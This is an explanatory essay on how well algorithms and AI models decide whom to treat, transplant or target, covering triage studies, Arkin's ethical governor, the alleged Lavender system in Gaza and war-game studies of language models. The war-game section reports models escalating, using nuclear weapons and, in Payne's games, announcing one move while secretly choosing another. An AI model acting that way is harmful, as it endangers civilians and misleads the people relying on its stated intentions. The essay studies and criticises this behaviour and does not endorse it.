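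In 2025 Andrew Taylor and colleagues reported on three American emergency departments that gave nurses a machine-learning tool. It estimated each new patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed, and suggested a priority level. The study covered more than 170,000 visits. After the tool was introduced, nurses were somewhat better at identifying the patients who went on to need such care, and patients moved through the department faster. This is better evidence than agreement with an expert, because it is based on what happened to the patients. But the study compared the periods before and after the tool was introduced instead of assigning patients at random, and it did not show that fewer patients died.

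Also in 2025, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's language model o1 on the records of just under 80 emergency patients in Boston. From the triage notes alone, the model gave the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, for about two-thirds of them. Two senior doctors who read the same notes did so for about half. Neither the model nor these doctors treated the patients, and a correct diagnosis is not the same as a correct decision about who should be treated first. The result still matters for triage, because a nurse who doesn't suspect a heart attack will not hurry. OpenAI has since replaced o1 several times.

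In a less encouraging 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, 60 written cases in 16 versions each. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in about half of the cases doctors classed as emergencies, it advised something less urgent than going to hospital at once. The study treated the doctors' opinion as correct, so it could not have shown the machine doing better than them.

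Scoring a model by its agreement with people penalizes it for correcting their mistakes. Suppose nurses miss 10 out of every 100 dangerously ill patients. A model that copies the nurses perfectly scores 100% and misses the same 10 patients, while a model that catches those 10 and otherwise agrees with the nurses scores lower.

The same limit applies to choosing patients for liver transplants. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* describes a group of language models that acts as a transplant selection committee. When tested on real registry records, the group was highly accurate at identifying patients who were likely to benefit. A registry can show what happened to the people who received livers, but not what would have happened if others had received them instead.

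### Time to argue

A formula that ranks liver patients can repeat the same mistake for years, and so can a car's software. Engineers can replay a crash and correct the code, as Uber's did, though too late for the woman its car killed in Tempe. But a patient whom a formula ranks too low today may still be alive to benefit when someone finds the fault next month.

That helps only if somebody looks. In September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the list of named offers, and the service removed the change after eight days. The cancer problem took over four years to correct, because each offer seemed normal and the harm showed only in the totals. The service had not explained the formula to Meredith, who could study her own case because a surgeon had put it online.

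An appeal lets people supply a fact that the formula lacks. Britain has a national panel that hears appeals for patients who fall outside the rules for joining the liver transplant list. Of the adults who had a transplant after a successful appeal, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. The ordinary criteria would have excluded these patients, so their doctors seem to have been right to seek exceptions. However, the panel had chosen them carefully and turned down others, mainly older people with cancer. A panel that overruled the formula whenever a doctor argued well would bring back the differences between centres that the national scheme was meant to remove.

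Emergencies leave much less room to correct a choice, but more than a crash does. A triage nurse can look at a waiting patient again after half an hour. Under New York's ventilator guidelines, hospitals were to reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 hours and again after 120. That gives doctors a chance to correct a bad first choice, but only by taking the ventilator away from someone still using it.

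## Who does better at deciding whom to attack in war?

No public field comparison of human targeting with targeting by autonomous weapons seems to exist. Armies seldom reveal how they chose a target, whereas hospitals record what happens to their patients and American regulators make companies report crashes involving their driverless cars. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

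A person who switches on an autonomous weapon leaves the choice of targets to it, and may not know whom it will hit, or when or where. We have to rely on legal argument, leaked accounts and simulations to judge whether such a weapon would choose better than a soldier.

### Two legal tests

The laws of war apply to attacks by machines as well as by soldiers, and two of their rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, military objects, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as giving a warning or using a smaller bomb.

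Distinction is a constraint, since no military benefit makes it lawful to target a civilian. Proportionality looks more like a utilitarian sum, but it leaves a lot out. Suppose a strike on an artillery battery would kill ten enemy gunners and, on average, one civilian, and would save five of the attacker's soldiers. A utilitarian who counted only these deaths would compare eleven with five and call off the strike. Under the legal test, the attacker leaves out the gunners and weighs the one civilian death against the military value of destroying the battery, so the strike is probably allowed. The test also leaves out which side is right to be fighting, which a utilitarian could hardly ignore.

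The two sides of the legal comparison have no common unit. Planners can count civilian deaths, but the military advantage may be a ruined radar station or a day's delay to a column of tanks. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the two differently, so it settled on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander".

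A programmer might try to convert everything into lives. If destroying the bridge kills four civilians and the day's delay it causes saves 20 of the attacker's soldiers, the strike saves a net 16 lives. But the 20 depends on what both armies do next. The law also gives no rate for exchanging a soldier's life for a civilian's, and if one civilian counts as six soldiers, the same strike is wrong.

### Counting civilians before a strike

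Armed forces already calculate the harm an attack might do to civilians. American planners follow a written method for estimating collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and civilian property. They first check whether any civilians or protected buildings are within range of the weapon's effects. If so, they look for a smaller weapon, a different fuse or a better angle of attack. If civilians would still be at risk, they estimate casualties from the area affected, the number of people who usually occupy it and the share of those people the weapon would harm.

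Suppose a bomb would affect 2,000 square metres of housing and kill half the people there. If there are ten people per 1,000 square metres by day and 25 at night, the estimate is 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10 deaths by day and 2 × 25 × 0.5 = 25 deaths at night.

The estimate can determine who decides. Commanders often need a superior's approval for strikes expected to cause casualties above a set threshold. With a threshold of 15, a local commander could approve the daytime strike but not the one at night. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The air commander later said that planners proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all.

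So a threshold of this kind does not limit deaths. Because it also applies to each strike separately, a commander can approve ten strikes with 14 expected deaths each, 140 in total, without needing anyone else's approval.

The method assumes that the planners have identified the target correctly. On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours. Commanders decided that the driver, who worked for an aid organisation, was preparing a bombing, and they ordered a strike that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. People made these decisions, and a better estimate of the blast would not have corrected their mistake about who he was.

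### Arkin's case for machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He made the case most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until someone shoots, while a soldier at a checkpoint who waits may die. It can combine information from many sensors quickly, and stress will not make it misread that information, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. It could also report crimes by the soldiers it works with.

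Much of Arkin's evidence about people comes from a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third thought torture acceptable if it would save a comrade's life. About one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants, for example by needlessly hitting them or damaging their property. Soldiers and Marines with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so.

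This is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, and some evidence that stress is one reason. But the survey did not count unlawful killings, and we can't infer how often a robot would fail from how often people do. Emotions can also restrain people, and a robot without anger would also lack pity. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who could lawfully have shot an enemy but let him live because he was bathing or lighting a cigarette.

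### The ethical governor

Arkin also designed software that checks each attack a robot proposes before the weapon can fire. He calls it an ethical governor. Roughly, it works in three steps:

1. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If the attack breaks any of them, the governor blocks it.
2. It checks that the robot's orders positively require an attack on this target. If they don't, the governor blocks it.
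3. It tries different weapons, aiming points and firing positions, looking for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even that would do too much harm for a target of this importance, the governor blocks the attack.

The third step minimises harm only among attacks that have passed the first two, and no benefit can override a prohibition, so this procedure is not purely utilitarian. It resembles the rescue drone whose engineer removes forbidden options before the drone maximises anything.

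Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 case in which an American drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. The military held its fire because the fighters were in a cemetery, and the governor did the same. A utilitarian might have attacked if the fighters were likely to kill more people later than would die in the strike. The test shows that the governor can apply a rule about cemeteries when it already knows it is dealing with one, but working out who the people are and what they are doing is much harder.

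Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is finding the weapon and aim that will do the least harm, and the hard one is deciding whether the military advantage justifies that harm. The governor can solve the easy problem by searching, but it relies on people for the hard one. They tell it how much civilian harm each kind of target justifies.

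### Recognition, dignity and responsibility

Sharkey's main objection concerns telling civilians from combatants. The 1977 treaty that sets out the two tests defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no features for a machine to detect. Uniforms help in some wars, but in others the fighters dress like everyone else, and a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals. Soldiers can often work out people's intentions from their behaviour, although the soldiers in Kabul could not.

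Arkin accepts that machines can't yet do this in general. He would start with narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, and has supported a moratorium until machines do better than soldiers, though not a permanent ban. Doing better than soldiers is a reasonable standard, but outsiders couldn't apply it unless armies published far more about their own mistakes.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that accuracy is not enough, because he thinks the law requires a person to consider whether killing a particular human being is justified, much as a trial requires a judge. Otherwise, in his view, the killing is arbitrary and violates the victim's dignity. Unlike the argument about acting for the right reasons, this one concerns what the victim is owed. Arkin replies that human soldiers already kill civilians unlawfully. If robots would kill fewer, it is hard to explain to the civilians they would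 have spared that they must die for the sake of dignity. Asaro's requirement would also rule out much ordinary warfare, since a gunner who shells a point on a map doesn't consider his victims one by one.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, asked in 2007 who would be responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer may have warned that it would sometimes make mistakes, the commander could not predict what it would do, and punishing the machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can fairly be blamed, armies should not use the weapon. Arkin's answer is a "responsibility advisor", which requires a human to explicitly accept responsibility before the mission and records who it was.

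Recording a person's name does not make it fair to blame them. But a commander who uses a weapon knowing that it picks the wrong target one time in ten can't claim to be surprised when it does. Sparrow's objection is therefore most convincing when nobody has measured how often the machine makes mistakes.

### Right 90% of the time

Even a measured error rate can mislead. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of combatants and 90% of civilians. An army uses it to scan 10,000 people in a city, of whom 1% are combatants, and 10,000 along a front line, of whom 95% are.

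| | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |
| Front line | 8,550 of 9,500 | 50 of 500 | 99% |

In the city, 11 of every 12 people the machine flags are civilians. For 90% of the people it flags there to be combatants, it could mislabel only 10 of the 9,900 civilians, or about one in a thousand.

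A soldier who was right 90% of the time would have the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer people to machines. But a soldier looks at one street at a time and usually has a reason to look there, while software can scan an entire population. The table also supports Arkin's preference for narrow tasks, because the same classifier can be lethal to civilians in one place and fairly safe in another.

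### What journalists alleged about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham alleged in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call that the Israeli military had used such software in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Conversation notes that his account relied on six unnamed sources. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, describes a system called Lavender that scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000.

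The officers reportedly accepted that Lavender was 90% accurate, which, according to Common Dreams, meant that 10% of the people marked for killing did not belong to Hamas's military wing. This is a different figure from the 90% in the table. A classifier that mislabelled a tenth of the civilians among Gaza's population of about 2.2 million would have marked over 200,000 of them. If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were wrong, it mislabelled fewer than two in every thousand non-members. That error rate would be impressive in most software, but it would still put 3,700 non-members on a list to be killed.

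People were supposed to check the names. Longreads (2024) quotes the report's claim that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. It is hard to see how such a check could catch the 3,700 people listed by mistake, since nearly all of them would presumably also be men.

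Abraham also reported that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. According to a copy of his investigation in the AI Incident Database, the army authorised more than 100 for a single commander. If 15 bystanders die in a strike and there is a 10% chance that the target is himself a civilian, the expected number of civilian deaths is 15.1. A perfect classifier would reduce it to 15. If the allegations are true, the number of civilians killed in each strike depended far more on the limit people set than on Lavender's errors.

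The investigation also describes how software estimated the number of civilians in a house. It took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half had gone, a house where ten people had lived counted as holding five. This may be right on average, but families tend to leave or stay together, so many of these houses would have held either ten people or none. A second system allegedly told the army when a marked man had come home. A man is more likely to go home to a house where his family still lives, so the software would have tended to underestimate the deaths in the houses the army bombed.

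The military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to designate people as targets (The Washington Times, 2024). According to The Conversation, it described Lavender as simply a database. An article in the AI Incident Database says that the military's rules require analysts to examine each identification independently, and that the military denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

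Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, compares the two accounts. They conflict less than they seem to, because a database that links intelligence about people could also be used to rank them, and a rule requiring independent checks doesn't show that anyone followed it. But nobody outside the military has verified the error rate, the 20 seconds or the permitted deaths. RUSI, a London defence think tank, says in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that verifying them would take full access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

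One of Abraham's sources made an argument close to Arkin's. The London Review of Books quotes the source as having "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and saying that the machine "did it coldly". Arkin hoped that machines' lack of emotion would prevent revenge killings, but it cannot do so if angry people choose how many bystanders may die.

### Language models at war

Software may also influence whether countries fight at all. Defence ministries are exploring language models for analysis and planning, and researchers have tested how such models behave in war games.

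*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now long out of date, in a simulated war game. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

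The escalation score is itself a set of weights. A nuclear action scores 60 and a non-violent escalation scores 12, so one nuclear action counts as much as five non-violent escalations. The researchers also tried other scales and described the study as a proof of concept.

Those games had no human players. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating teams of experts. GPT-3.5's choices statistically matched the experts' on 16 of 21 actions, GPT-4's on 10 and GPT-4o's on 9. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. Telling a model that the players it simulated were pacifists or aggressive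 sociopaths made no significant difference. The game was designed to have no best move, so it can show that models and experts differ but not which chose better.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each turn, both announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

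In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Models launched an all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini did so once, on purpose. GPT-5.2 did so twice, both times because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

Payne's rules help explain these results. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The number of people who died did not count toward winning. A model that used nuclear weapons may have been playing well by those rules, and a person told to win the same game might have used them too. A real commander has advisers and legal duties, is not limited to a list of options, and may die in the war. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

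In a larger test of single decisions, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in many versions, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (GLM, another Chinese model). Actual use was much rarer, with Gemini highest at 1.9%.

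This does not necessarily contradict Payne. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of the games would include it.

The models were also inconsistent. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that treating countries differently may make strategic sense, but giving the same country different advice about the same crisis does not. A general who asked such a model only once would not know that it might answer differently if asked again.

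### Reliability and the rules

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018) reports that more than 3,100 signed a petition against the project. The article also warns of a machine that shoots better than any soldier but can't judge whether a target is appropriate.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove vital to national defence. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and said it had no interest in weapons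 that operate without human involvement. It then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company went to court.

The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found gives Amodei's argument some support, although they tested advice about nuclear crises, not target recognition. His argument would no longer apply to a more reliable model, but Asaro's objection still would.

The US Defense Department issued the main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, and developers must test them realistically. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt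 from the senior review.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Arkin's robot would be illegal under this proposal even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier. A system that only shoots down missiles could remain legal, within limits on where, when and how armies use it.

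Governments considered such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group had agreed in September on elements of a possible agreement but had not decided whether it would be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference gave the experts two more years to draft an agreement and recommend its legal status. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports Human Rights Watch's complaint that this just postponed the problem.

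The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. A month before the conference, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could negotiate somewhere else, as supporters of a ban on landmines did. The landmine talks produced a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it.
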